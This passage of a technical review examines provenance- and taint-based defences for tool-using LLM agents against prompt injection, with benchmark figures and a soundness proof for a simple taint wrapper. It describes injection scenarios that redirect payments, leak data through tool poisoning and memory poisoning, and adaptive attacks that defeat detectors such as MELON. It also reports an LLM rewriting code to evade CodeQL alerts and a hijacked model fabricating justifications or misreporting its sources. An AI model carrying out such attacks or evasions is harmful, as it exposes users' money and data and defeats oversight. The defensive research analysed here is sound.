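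The search fails if the model writes the number out in words or scatters short pieces of it through a message. Li, Wang and colleagues state that the search misses paraphrases, translations, arithmetic encodings and short fragments, and that short secrets also match innocent text.

They also list strings recreated by the model among the cases that their record of origins doesn't capture. In REWRITTEN, the converted account number would look like a new value unconnected to the email. PACE has a second check for this. It converts the user's request into permissions that limit the actions, targets, arguments and budget, and it refuses calls that exceed them. Nothing the model writes can widen these permissions. If they name Dana as the only payee, this check stops both REWRITTEN and STEERED. But the software has to interpret "pay Dana the 40 euros I owe her" correctly, which the paper assumes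 and no automatic check covers. In the experiments, PACE used policies and tool descriptions prepared for each benchmark.

An experiment with the open model Qwen-3.8-27B measured the contribution of each of the two checks separately. PASB is a benchmark for personal assistants that run on a user's own computer.

| Checks switched on | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | PASB: attacks that succeeded |
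|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% |
| Origins only | 0% | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Permissions only | 0% | 64.6% | 0% |
| Full PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

The origin check alone stopped the AgentDojo attacks mainly because it blocked most of the agent's work. The permissions alone did nearly as well as the full system on these measures. In the full system, the permissions can also restore a call that the origin check has blocked, so the tested version is more permissive than the one the paper's theorems cover.

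On the full AgentDojo benchmark, the most successful type of attack got past PACE 0% of the time with Qwen, 5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8% with GPT-5.6-luna. Without PACE, the rates were 48%, almost 100% and 100%. PACE lowered the task completion rate by at most three percentage points on any of the full benchmarks. The drop can be much larger on particular tasks. In the smaller experiment, PACE cut the completion rate on AgentDyn from 66.7% to 33.3%.

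The comparisons with other defences need more caution. The same paper reports that the worst type of attack succeeded against CaMeL 28% of the time with one model and 36% with another, while earlier AgentDojo tests found no successful attacks when CaMeL's policies were on. The setup or the choice of attacks must have differed.

PACE was also tested against an adaptive search on 30 pairs of tasks and attacks. The search succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE, though with so few pairs the true success rate against PACE could still be up to about 11%. In all 30 attacks, the attacker's goal was something the user's request didn't authorise, so the experiment doesn't cover cases such as a forged invoice that the user has asked the agent to pay.

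### Contracts for individual arguments

In *PACE*, the permissions come from the user's request. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, attach rules to the tools instead. Their system, PACT, gives each tool argument a role. For example, a web page may supply the body of an email, which has the role "content", but not the recipient, which has the role "target". Other roles cover commands, credentials, object selection, and settings that change a tool's behaviour.

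Each value has a set of origins O and a trust level τ. From highest to lowest, the levels are trusted, user, tool output and external. When two values are combined, the result keeps all the origins and takes the lower level:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)⟩

This is Denning's join in a different notation. Before a call, PACT requires each argument vᵢ to satisfy

τ(vᵢ) ≥ τᵢ  and  O(vᵢ) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅

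where τᵢ is the minimum trust for that argument and Fᵢ is a set of forbidden origins. Keeping the full set of origins guards against values that become more trusted as they pass through several tools. In a controlled test, PACT stopped all the attacks with this history and 80% of them without it.

By default, PACT requires at least user-level trust for an account number but gives results from internal tools only the level below. It would therefore block Dana's payment until a developer raised the contact list's trust level.

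The merge rule is sound only if the software knows which values the model combined, and PACT has to guess. Its procedure tries these steps in order:

1. Look for an exact match in the user's text or in trusted constants.
2. Look for an exact match in earlier tool results.
3. Look for a conversion that the software recognises with high confidence.
4. If the origin is still unclear and the argument could redirect an action, assign low trust.
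5. Otherwise, ask a language model, and assign low trust if it isn't confident.

This procedure handles REWRITTEN well. If the software recognises the conversion from words to digits, the account number inherits the email's low trust, and if it doesn't, the number gets low trust by default. Coincidental matches can mislead the check because it searches the user's text first. If the user asks for a summary of Milan's email and a payment to Dana, the check treats "Milan" as the user's own word even when the model copied it from the email. The check also lets STEERED through if the contact list is trusted.

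On 20 real tools, the automatic procedure assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right origin to 77.4%. If errors were independent, PACT would get both origins right in about 60% of calls to a tool with two arguments, such as `pay`. Assigning too little trust blocks legitimate work, and assigning too much can let an attack through. Fan and colleagues consider excessive trust in a tool's output the most serious remaining error. Systematic mistakes in the roles are also dangerous. When Fan and colleagues deliberately labelled every target as content, the share of attacks that PACT stopped fell to 40%.

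PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios when the researchers supplied the correct origins. In the same test, their simplified versions of FIDES and CaMeL did much worse because they judged each call as a whole. The comparison is unfair to FIDES, which also supports separate rules for different arguments.

The AgentDojo results, which use automatically inferred origins, are a better guide to practice. With GPT-4o-mini, PACT completed 46.4% of tasks, compared with 59.8% for an undefended agent and 30.9% for CaMeL. The PACT paper's results table shows it stopping every attack with all five models tested, but the paper's text gives a rate of 96.3% for two of them.

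The security test used only 27 injection tasks, and the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of them. PACT therefore had at most three attacks to stop per model.

### When the model reports its own sources

String matching can't recognise most rewritten values, but the model that rewrote them might be able to identify their sources. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) adds instructions to the agent's system prompt and extra fields to its tool descriptions, so that the model has to give the source of every argument and label the value as copied, derived or generated. Software removes these fields before the tool runs. The agent's program and model stay the same, but changing the prompt goes slightly beyond a pure drop-in wrapper.

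The software uses these reports to build a graph whose nodes are the user's request and the tool calls. An arrow runs from each source to the call that used it. If the model names a source that doesn't exist in the run, Agent-Sentry marks it as unknown and treats it as hostile.

An honest report would expose REWRITTEN, and it could also expose STEERED if the model named the email as the reason for choosing Milan. But the reporting model has just read the attacker's email. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that attackers can influence the reports, so the software checks them against the recorded text. If the model reports copying an account number from a trusted source, but the number appears only in an email, the software raises a warning. This check would miss a false report in REWRITTEN, because the digits appear in neither the trusted source nor the email. Another check could still raise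 a warning, for example if the model reports making up an account number and this has never happened in normal runs. To avoid coincidental matches, the search through untrusted text ignores values shorter than three characters, so it would miss an amount of 90 copied from an email.

Agent-Sentry then decides in up to three stages. The first compares the graph with patterns from earlier runs, using either a trained classifier or a set of rules, and allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear. The rule-based version allows a call if none of its patterns apply. For unclear calls, the second stage checks whether sensitive values are known from legitimate runs or come from a trusted source that contains them. An LLM judge decides any calls that are still unclear.

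The judge therefore decides many NEEDED cases. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file and the account number is new, the judge checks whether the number comes from the bill or from an instruction inserted into it. According to the paper, this won't reliably stop a forged bill that looks genuine.

*Agent-Sentry*'s abstract reports that the system allowed 95.1% of harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of successful attacks. The rules behind these figures were tested on the same runs they were fitted to. The other results in the table below come from data that was not used for fitting.

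| Test runs | Data used for fitting | Classifier: harmless runs allowed / attacks blocked | Rules: harmless runs allowed / attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | Other runs from that benchmark | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Mostly other runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
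| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | Not tested | 95.1% / 94.3% |

The classifier blocked nearly a third or more of the harmless runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Sequeira and Iqbal explain that users in these benchmarks often leave details such as account numbers entirely to a file or email, while requests in their own benchmark usually state at least one such detail. NEEDED was therefore common in the two harder benchmarks.

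The judge alone performed about as well as the full system on Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With a less carefully tuned prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. When the provenance stages are added, the classifier version sends only 3.1% of decisions to the judge, which reduces the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

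The block rate stayed between 90.8% and 92.3% when the researchers varied the wording of the injections. But these general-purpose attacks didn't try to make the model misreport its sources, so they are weak evidence of how well the system would block an attacker who knows how it works.

### The same choice in static analysis

Tools that search source code for security flaws have a similar problem with library functions. CodeQL, which GitHub uses to scan code, follows data from sources to sinks. For library functions it doesn't follow data into, it relies on handwritten summaries of which inputs can affect which outputs. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, explain that CodeQL doesn't track data through a call that has no summary. This design deliberately sacrifices soundness for precision and speed. If CodeQL treated the output of every unknown function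 as tainted, developers would get many more false alarms.

They measured what this costs by having a language model rewrite code with known vulnerabilities while keeping the flaws. They gave the model CodeQL's alert but not its summaries. With three attempts for each of 172 vulnerable flows, it removed the alert in 26.2% of them, at about 51 cents per success. In one case, the original code built a shell command by adding strings together, and the new version joined the same pieces from a list. The program still ran the same command, but CodeQL stopped tracking the data at the join. When they asked the model only to refactor the code and didn't show it the alerts, it removed none of them.

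An agent's wrapper has the same choice at every model call. If it treats the model like a library function without a summary, it counts any text that doesn't match the untrusted record as clean and lets REWRITTEN through. If it assumes that everything in the prompt affects everything in the reply, it applies the join rule again and refuses Dana's payment.

A partial summary, like PACE's list of encodings, covers only the transformations someone thought of. Of the 70 successful rewrites that Cao and colleagues collected, 64 exploited functions that CodeQL covered only partly. Most of these involved a function that splits web addresses into parts, where CodeQL followed data into the query but not the path.

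CodeQL's developers can repair such a gap by reading the function's documentation and completing the summary. A language model has no fixed behaviour to document, because it can copy, translate, encode or ignore the same text depending on the prompt. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how much a text influenced each run, by measuring similarity in meaning or by changing the text and running the model again.

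## Can influence be traced after a model has rewritten the text?

A drop-in wrapper sits outside the model, so it can only infer whether an email influenced a `pay` call. It can compare the email's text with the finished call, but in REWRITTEN the two share no string, and in STEERED the call contains nothing from the email. The model's reasoning might show the influence, but the harness may receive it only as a summary or in encrypted form, as in Codex. Even a complete transcript wouldn't be conclusive, because a hijacked model can make up a justification for a malicious call, as He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard*.

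### Comparing meanings after the run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that audits an agent's log after the run. It builds a graph whose nodes are tool calls and whose edges carry labels from sources to later calls. When the agent saves text to long-term memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the text. If the agent saved an email as a note on Monday and used that note to make a payment on Thursday, NeuroTaint would still link the payment to the email.

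For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint collects the sources that could have reached it and looks for their content in the arguments:

1. It looks for a random marker that it added to the source's text when the agent read it.
2. It finds the longest series of characters that occurs in the same order in both texts, and reports a match if this is at least 15% of the shorter text's length.
3. It turns both texts into vectors with an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A cosine similarity of 0.60 or more is a match.
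4. It repeats the comparison on short chunks of the source, so that a long page doesn't drown out one injected paragraph.

The third step can catch a paraphrased sentence, but it probably helps less in REWRITTEN, because an account number has little meaning for the vectors to capture.

If all four steps fail, NeuroTaint looks for implicit influence. It replaces the suspect tool result with neutral text, such as a message that the search found nothing, and a language model judges whether the agent would still make the call. A "no" counts as evidence of influence. In STEERED, the judge would see a request that names Dana and a payment to Milan, so it should answer "no". The printed prompt has the judge predict what the agent would do, although one of the paper's examples describes this step as querying the agent again. The judge supplies its own confidence score, which Cai and colleagues say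 is not a calibrated probability.

### How far to trust NeuroTaint's score

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence a sink. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, where recall is the share of real flows that it flagged. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

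F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

NeuroTaint scored 0.928, and a baseline modelled on FIDES scored 0.522. NeuroTaint found 75 of the 85 flows that required comparing meanings and 37 of the 40 implicit ones.

The baseline poorly represents sound label tracking. It missed 92 of the 200 flows, whereas the join rule misses none if the developer labels every source and the labels survive in memory. Forty of the misses came from four frameworks in which the baseline flagged nothing in any scenario. That seems to be due more to how it was connected to those frameworks than to a limit of tracking. The baseline itself was weak on flows that crossed between sessions or agents, finding only 5 of 30 because its labels didn't persist.

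F1 also penalises the caution that soundness requires. A tracker that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. It would beat the baseline and lose badly to NeuroTaint, although it would miss nothing and NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. (It would also be useless in practice.)

Of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms, 14 came from harmless scenarios in which the output merely covered the same topic as an untrusted source. It flagged every scenario of that kind, but only one of 140 ordinary control scenarios. The settings may have helped keep that second number low. For what the paper calls "safe-control policies", the threshold for similarity in meaning was 0.95 instead of 0.60. If these policies applied to the harmless control scenarios, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint was least sensitive where any alarm would count as an error. Real traffic isn't sorted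 this way, so precision would probably be lower in use.

TaintBench labels each scenario by what it was designed to do. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1-mini, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink, but those scenarios still counted as flows to find. On two older benchmarks built by other researchers, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same (0.994 and 0.993 on one, 0.760 each on the other). Those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows, so they test a different ability from TaintBench.

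NeuroTaint can help an investigator find the email behind a suspicious payment, but it can't stop the payment. It also reads the agent's reasoning, which a wrapper may not be able to access. The test took a majority vote over five runs of each scenario, whereas a real payment happens only once.

### Running the model again with a different input

Other defences act before a tool call runs. They give the same model an altered version of the conversation and compare the call it proposes with the original one. This comparison doesn't require running the second call, so no tool runs twice.

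AttriGuard uses a language model to rewrite the untrusted text in each new tool result so that it influences the agent less. The rewrite turns code-like structures into prose and direct instructions into descriptions of the text's content. A stricter setting also removes claims that one action requires another. The agent's model then repeats the current step with the rewritten results but the same earlier actions, so that small differences in planning don't accumulate.

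A proposed call passes if the repeated step calls the same tool with the same arguments. If only the tool matches, a judge model checks whether the call fits the user's task. In STEERED, the original step proposes paying Milan and the repeated step should propose paying Dana, so the judge should reject the payment to Milan.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds masked runs, in which an instruction to summarise the tool results replaces the user's request. It lists every call the model proposes in these runs, since the model may propose the attacker's call several steps earlier than the real agent does. It then compares these calls with the real agent's as vectors and raises an alarm if any pair is similar enough. A call in a masked run doesn't count as an attack on its own, because many injections never affect the real agent.

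| Method | What the software changes | If the call stays the same | If the call changes or disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | It weakens instructions in tool results | The call runs | The software blocks the call, unless the judge accepts the change |
| MELON | It replaces the user's request | The software raises an alarm | The call runs |

MELON tests whether an action depends on the user's request, while noninterference requires that the action not depend on the email. An action can depend on both, and MELON may then miss the attack. Suppose an email makes the agent send Milan the amount the user owes Dana. The masked run, which hides the user's request, has no amount to copy, so its call may look different enough to avoid an alarm. AttriGuard is closer to noninterference because it varies the email, but it tries only one alternative, and noninterference covers every possible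 email.

This kind of test fails when the user's task requires untrusted content to influence the action. If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in an email, the account number should change when the email does. He and colleagues therefore exclude tasks in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine the action. They also exclude attacks that need no tool call. Together, these exclusions removed 62 of 944 AgentDojo attack cases from their tests.

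### Noise and redundant causes

A model may propose different calls from the same context, so a changed call doesn't prove that the email caused the change. He and colleagues define the email's effect on a call c as

CE(c) = log Pr(c | original results) − log Pr(c | results without steering)

The agent's software can't read these probabilities through a typical API, so AttriGuard relies on one repetition. Suppose an injection makes the agent pay Milan in 90% of runs, and the weakened version still does so in 10%. The injection has a large effect, but one time in ten the repeated step will produce the same payment and AttriGuard will let it through. More repetitions would help, but it takes about 96 to estimate a probability near one half to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

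Noise also blocks legitimate work. If each call has an independent 2% chance of failing to reappear, an agent that makes 18 calls has about a 30% chance of losing at least one. He et al. found a similar effect with Llama 3.3 on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can need up to 18 calls. Task completion fell by roughly 20% even without an attack, which they attribute to unstable tool calls over long runs.

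An influence can go undetected when more than one source has the same effect. Suppose two emails each contain enough to make the agent pay Milan. Removing either one leaves the payment unchanged, so a test that removes one source at a time, as NeuroTaint does, finds no influence from either. Testing every combination would solve the problem, but ten emails have 1,023 non-empty combinations.

AttriGuard weakens all the tool results at once, which avoids that problem but leaves another. When it repeats a step, it keeps the agent's earlier actions word for word, including any text the model wrote alongside its calls. If the agent has already restated the attacker's claim in its own words, the claim stays in the context even after the email is weakened. The repeated step can then still produce the payment because of text that came from the email.

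### Cost, access and adaptive attacks

With Llama 3.3, AttriGuard raised the agent's input from 22,800 to 45,400 tokens per task and the average time from 14 to 41 seconds. The token counts exclude tokens used by the models that rewrite and judge. CaMeL took 105 seconds in the same comparison. Both AttriGuard and MELON need the agent's full conversation and the ability to query its model with an altered copy. A developer who controls the model calls can provide this, but a hook that receives only tool calls and results can't.

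AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo with the four models tested, but this depended on how thoroughly it rewrote the text. With GPT-4.1-mini, the mildest rewriting setting let 12.2% of one kind of attack through.

He et al. then adapted the search that Nasr et al. had used against other defences. The attacker knew how each defence worked, received information about its decisions and had 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack's success rate against MELON rose from 0% to 82%, even though the MELON paper's title calls the defence provable. The rate against AttriGuard rose from 0% to 6.6% with Gemini, and to 9.8% with Llama 3.3. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini increased the success rate against MELON to 90%, while the rate against AttriGuard stayed at 6.6%.

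The difference is real, and it makes sense that an attack has more trouble surviving a rewrite than getting past a similarity check. But He et al., who designed AttriGuard, ran the test themselves and used the strictest rewriting setting. Only four attacks succeeded on Gemini, so the true success rate for this attack search could be between about 2% and 16%. A better search might find text that still steers the agent after being rewritten as a plain report, or that makes the rewriting model leave an instruction intact. He et al. acknowledge that AttriGuard is not provably robust.

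### Asking a model for the evidence

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, which uses a model to look for evidence that supports a proposed tool call. It checks in three stages whether the chosen tool serves some part of the user's request, whether each argument follows from the request or earlier results, and whether the request has only one reasonable interpretation. If the user wants to request 30 dollars from Daniel and the agent proposes sending him the money instead, the call fails the first check.

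ProvenanceGuard breaks the judgement of alignment into specific checks. Compared with a model that judged alignment without those checks, it reduced the average error rate on misaligned runs across 11 models from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. On the second benchmark, it also interrupted fewer successful runs, 13.0% instead of 31.2%.

She and colleagues designed it for honest mistakes, however, not for malicious behaviour. The evidence for an argument can come from any earlier tool result, whoever wrote it. In STEERED, the guard could detect that the request names Dana. In NEEDED, a forged invoice supplies traceable evidence for the attacker's account number. The guard can therefore establish that something in the context supports a payment even when an attacker controls that support.

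### Tracking first, then judging

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) combines tracking with a judge to protect secrets. In its system, FlowSeal, someone registers sensitive records, along with their owners, before the agent starts. Code outside the model monitors every tool call. When a tool returns a registered record, the code adds it to a list of records at risk. When the agent tries to write or send something, the code allows the action if the recipient is trusted and refuses it if the recipient is blacklisted. For any other recipient, a separate model receives the records at risk and the proposed output, but not the agent's conversation, and returns only SAFE or BLOCKED.

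For content c and destination d, the rule is

allow if label(c) ⊑ label(d), or judge(c, d) = SAFE

Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a sensitive record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the judge wrongly answers SAFE. The proof assumes that every outgoing call passes through the code and that the labels are right. Having code call the judge is useful because a persuasive conversation can't prevent the call. But the theorem doesn't limit how often the judge is wrong.

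One of the attacks tested against FlowSeal shows why comparing strings wouldn't be enough. The attacker gives the agent a shared page that mixes true and false statements about a patient, and has it delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the remaining statements show the attacker what is true. This is an implicit flow, since the secret affects only which deletions the agent makes. The attack exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items under an earlier defence based on instructions to the model, and 2.3% under FlowSeal. Across all eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%.

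The judge accounts for nearly all of FlowSeal's usefulness. In tests of another attack, in which the agent fills in part of a shared document, Shim and colleagues replaced the judge with a fixed answer:

| Judge for unknown recipients | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The data owners in this test ignored all requests for approval, so a judge that always refused left the agent unable to complete anything. The judge refused every message it checked, yet 1.3% still leaked, so either some information left by another route or the model that scored the leaks made mistakes.

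When owners did grant permission, FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of the authorised disclosures, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, mainly because its agent asked for permission less often. Shim and colleagues identify paraphrase as the judge's main failure. They also note that an attacker might split a secret across several messages that each look harmless. They leave prompt injection out of scope, so the results don't show how the judge handles text written to manipulate it.

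The same arrangement would work less well for payments. A judge can check whether an outgoing message shares meaning with a secret, but in STEERED the `pay` call holds only Milan's details from the contact list, so comparing it with the emails may reveal nothing. The judge would also need to know what the user wanted, which would make it an action judge of the kind described earlier.

### What a guarantee would need

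All these methods recover some flows that string matching misses, and AttriGuard has held up better under attack than most detectors. But each method relies on a similarity threshold, a sampled reply or a model's assessment. As with a detector, an attacker who can influence any of these can search for a case that the method gets wrong, and an average error rate doesn't limit how often such a search succeeds.

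The sound alternative is to treat everything the model produces after reading untrusted text as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues trace this idea to Biba's integrity model, in which a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level and may no longer change anything more trusted. A wrapper can apply this rule without knowing what the model did with the email, but the rule has the same drawback as in the earlier example of Dana's 40 euros.

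Access to the model's internals could in principle allow finer labels, but measurements taken there can be wrong too. Low attention to an email, for example, doesn't prove that the email had no effect. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Attention Tracker, a detector that reads a model's attention weights. It separated attacks from harmless inputs perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks on another benchmark. An adaptive attack that changed only the separator between the data and the injected instruction raised the miss rate to 100%. AgentWatcher and BASIS also use attention weights, and their results are likewise error rates on test sets.

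Labeling Dana's payment as trusted would still require proof that no possible email could have changed the payment. The practical way to guarantee this is to generate the payment in a fresh conversation without the emails, as in LLMbda, provided that the decision to pay also comes from trusted input. A wrapper can't do this without changing how the agent runs.

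## What can a drop-in wrapper soundly guarantee?

A wrapper can guarantee that no payment goes out once an email could have affected it, but it can't prove that an email had no effect on Dana's payment. The guarantee holds for any model and any injection, but enforcing it blocks many payments the user wanted. Looser rules allow some of those payments but guarantee less.

### Refusing every sink after the first read

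The strict rule needs one flag per session:

```
tainted = false                          # when a session starts

before a tool runs:
    if tainted and the tool is a sink:   refuse the call
    if the tool is a source:             tainted = true
    allow the call
```

A source here means any tool whose results outsiders can influence. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file has the same form. The proof below extends the earlier comparison of two mailboxes to every sink. The result follows from the definitions and isn't a published theorem.

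Let t be the trusted inputs, r the random numbers the model uses to choose its words, and u and u′ two versions of everything that outsiders can write. Sinks(t, r, u) is the list of sink calls that run, with their arguments. The claim is that

for all t, r, u and u′:  Sinks(t, r, u) = Sinks(t, r, u′)

1. At the start, the prompt contains only trusted text, so the model writes the same first call in both runs.
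2. Until the agent calls a source, every tool returns the same result in both runs. The prompts stay identical, and so does the next call.
3. When the agent calls its first source, the wrapper sets the flag. The prompts may differ from then on, but no sink runs in either case.

Every sink call that runs therefore comes from the part where the two runs are identical and the model has seen only trusted text. Since the lists match for every r, their probabilities match too, so the agent satisfies noninterference for integrity.

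The proof holds however the model behaves after the read, even if an injection unfolds over twenty steps or depends on a secret. The injection also can't affect whether Dana is paid, because the wrapper would refuse that payment anyway.

### What the proof takes for granted

The argument needs four premises, and published attacks show how easily some of them fail.

Every call must pass through the wrapper. Dongol mentions that this fails when a browser is outside the monitor's control. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) acknowledges that the guarantee of the monitor it describes, ARM, depends on the developer routing every tool call through it, which ARM's own code can't ensure. A shell needs particular care because a single command can download a page and upload a file. If the harness runs several calls in parallel, the wrapper also has to receive them in a definite order.

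The source labels must be correct. A calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it. Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. In an attack called tool poisoning, whoever runs a malicious MCP server plants an instruction in a tool's description. The client adds tool descriptions to the prompt at the start of a session, before the agent has called any source, so the flag is still false. A developer who connects an untrusted server would therefore have to start the session with the flag set to true. Disabling only that server's tools isn't enough, because the description can also make the agent misuse a trusted server's email tool, as Dongol shows.

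The proof assumes that the agent's memory contains no untrusted content when the session starts. In the SpAIware attack, a page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages, and loading the image sent them to the attacker. The wrapper can treat loading the memory as reading a source, or the developer can list the tool that writes to memory as a sink. With the second option, the proof also covers writes to memory, so whatever one session saves is safe for the next to load.

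Finally, if a source tool also sends data out, the wrapper must count it as a sink too. Fetching a web page, for example, reveals the requested address to whoever runs the site. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected program reads one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on a secret. The agent makes no sink call, but the server's log shows which page the agent requested. A tool that fetches web pages must therefore count as both a source and a sink. The agent can then fetch only one page, which it must choose before reading anything untrusted, and it can't follow links from that page. The final answer is also a sink if the application automatically loads images in it.

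### The price of the strict rule

If the agent reads the emails first, the wrapper refuses Dana's 40 euros, and the agent can't complete NEEDED. A reported attack on an agent using GitHub's MCP server shows the same conflict in a real task. A stranger posted an issue in a public repository instructing the agent to collect private data and publish it in a pull request. Withdrawing the pull-request tool once the agent has read an issue stops this attack, but Dongol points out that the user had asked the agent to address the issues, which may itself require a pull request.

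A developer can relax the rule without weakening the proof. The first time the agent calls `read_email`, the hook can hold back the call and return a fixed warning that payments won't be available once the agent has read the emails. The model can then pay Dana before it opens the mailbox. The warning contains no outside text, so the payment still comes from trusted text alone. This works only when the payment doesn't depend on the emails.

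The user can also start a new session for the payment, and the wrapper can clear its flag when it receives a new session identifier. This is safe only if the new session starts empty. A harness might carry over a summary of the old conversation, and the emails' influence would come with it.

Dongol gives an example of restoring tools too early. An agent alternates between reading a private report from the user and reading an email. Each email withdraws the `send` tool, and the next report restores it. In the second round, the agent's context still holds the first email, which can now make the agent send out the new report. Restoring the tool only after clearing the context prevents this.

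### Allowing a fixed set of payments

The wrapper can allow some sink calls after the read if it limits them to a set determined by trusted inputs. Under trusted matching, for example, the payee must be in the contact list and the amount in the user's request. The wrapper fixes this set before the first read, so nothing the agent reads can enlarge it.

COPIED and REWRITTEN still fail, because the attacker's account isn't in the contact list. STEERED can succeed, but the attacker can only choose among permitted payments. The following calculation illustrates how much choice that leaves, but it isn't a published result.

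Suppose the contact list contains Dana, Milan and a plumber called Vera, and the user asks the agent to summarise the emails, pay Dana 40 euros and pay Milan 90. Three payees and two amounts give six permitted payments. If the wrapper allows only one payment after the read, the emails can affect which of the six goes out, or whether any does. That makes seven outcomes, and

log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits

If the wrapper allows up to n payments, the number of possible sequences is

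1 + 6 + 6² + … + 6ⁿ = (6ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 5

| Payments allowed | Possible sequences | Bits | Most that could go to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.8 | 90 euros |
| 2 | 43 | 5.4 | 180 euros |
| 5 | 9,331 | 13.2 | 450 euros |
| 10 | 72,559,411 | 26.1 | 900 euros |

The number of bits measures how many options the attacker has, not how much harm they can do. Even with just two permitted payments, the wrong one could cost the user a month's rent, so a developer should state the maximum loss as well as the number of options.

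Repeated payments can also carry a secret. If Milan wrote the malicious email, he can see whether each payment to him is 40 or 90 euros. Up to ten payments allow 2,047 different sequences, including the empty one, which is enough to encode any three-digit code in the agent's context. Up to thirteen payments would be enough for a four-digit PIN.

A limit on the number of payments reduces both risks but doesn't ensure that the right payment goes out. Dongol describes an agent that may send only one message. An injected call uses up that limit by sending a password reset code, and the monitor then blocks the agent's planned reply. Similarly, an email could make the agent pay Vera first, and the monitor would then block the payment to Dana. If the agent pays Dana before reading anything, the limit blocks any injected payment that follows.

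The wrapper would do better to permit only the two payments the user asked for, 40 euros to Dana and 90 to Milan, once each. An attacker could then only prevent or reorder them, which leaves five possible sequences, or about 2.3 bits. But string search can't determine which amount belongs to which person. Some component has to interpret the request before the agent reads the emails, and the guarantee holds only if that interpretation is correct. The user could check it by confirming the two payments at the start.

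### The fence theorem

Dongol proves a theorem about fences that allows some tools to keep working after the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem applies to an agent that follows a plan fixed from the user's request before that read. An injection can make the model insert extra calls between the plan's steps. At the first untrusted read, a monitor withdraws a chosen set of tools and never restores them.

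The theorem establishes relative security, which means that injections reveal nothing the same agent couldn't have revealed with a model that ignores them. It holds for every plan under these conditions:

- The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call.
- Each injection adds a single call and leaves the plan's own steps unchanged.
- The model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on secrets or on the monitor's earlier answers.
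- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refusals.
- The run ends. For runs that may continue forever, the proof also requires that the model can't go on obeying injections without end.

The proof compares the monitored agent with a reference agent whose model never follows injected instructions. Whenever the monitored agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently blocks it, and the reference agent waits. Both agents then take the same step of the plan with the same tools available. The attacker receives the same messages from both, so the injection reveals nothing new.

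The conditions rule out some simple attacks. In one example, the plan reads an attacker's email and later sends it back, so the `send` tool has to stay available. An injected program replaces the stored email with a secret without making any call, and the plan's own `send` step then delivers the secret to the attacker. Discarding the changes made by injected programs prevents this, provided the monitor also blocks their reads.

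The theorem also doesn't cover a monitor that restricts a tool instead of withdrawing it. Suppose that after the read, the monitor lets the agent fetch web pages only from one newsletter's address. An injection can make the agent request the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden address if it is 1. The permitted request contains no secret, but an attacker who can see whether it went out learns the bit.

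### Early, middle and late fences

The position of the fence is as important as the choice of tools. Dongol compares three plans that withdraw the `send` tool at different points:

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected call could send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, withdraw `send` | The secret |
| Middle | Read the email, withdraw `send`, read a secret | Private data the agent already held |
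| Early | Withdraw `send`, read the email, read a secret | Nothing |

The middle fence may be unsafe even though the agent loses the tool before reading the new secret. The agent may already hold data from an earlier session, and the model can act on the email immediately after reading it. The pseudocode above therefore sets its flag before the source runs.

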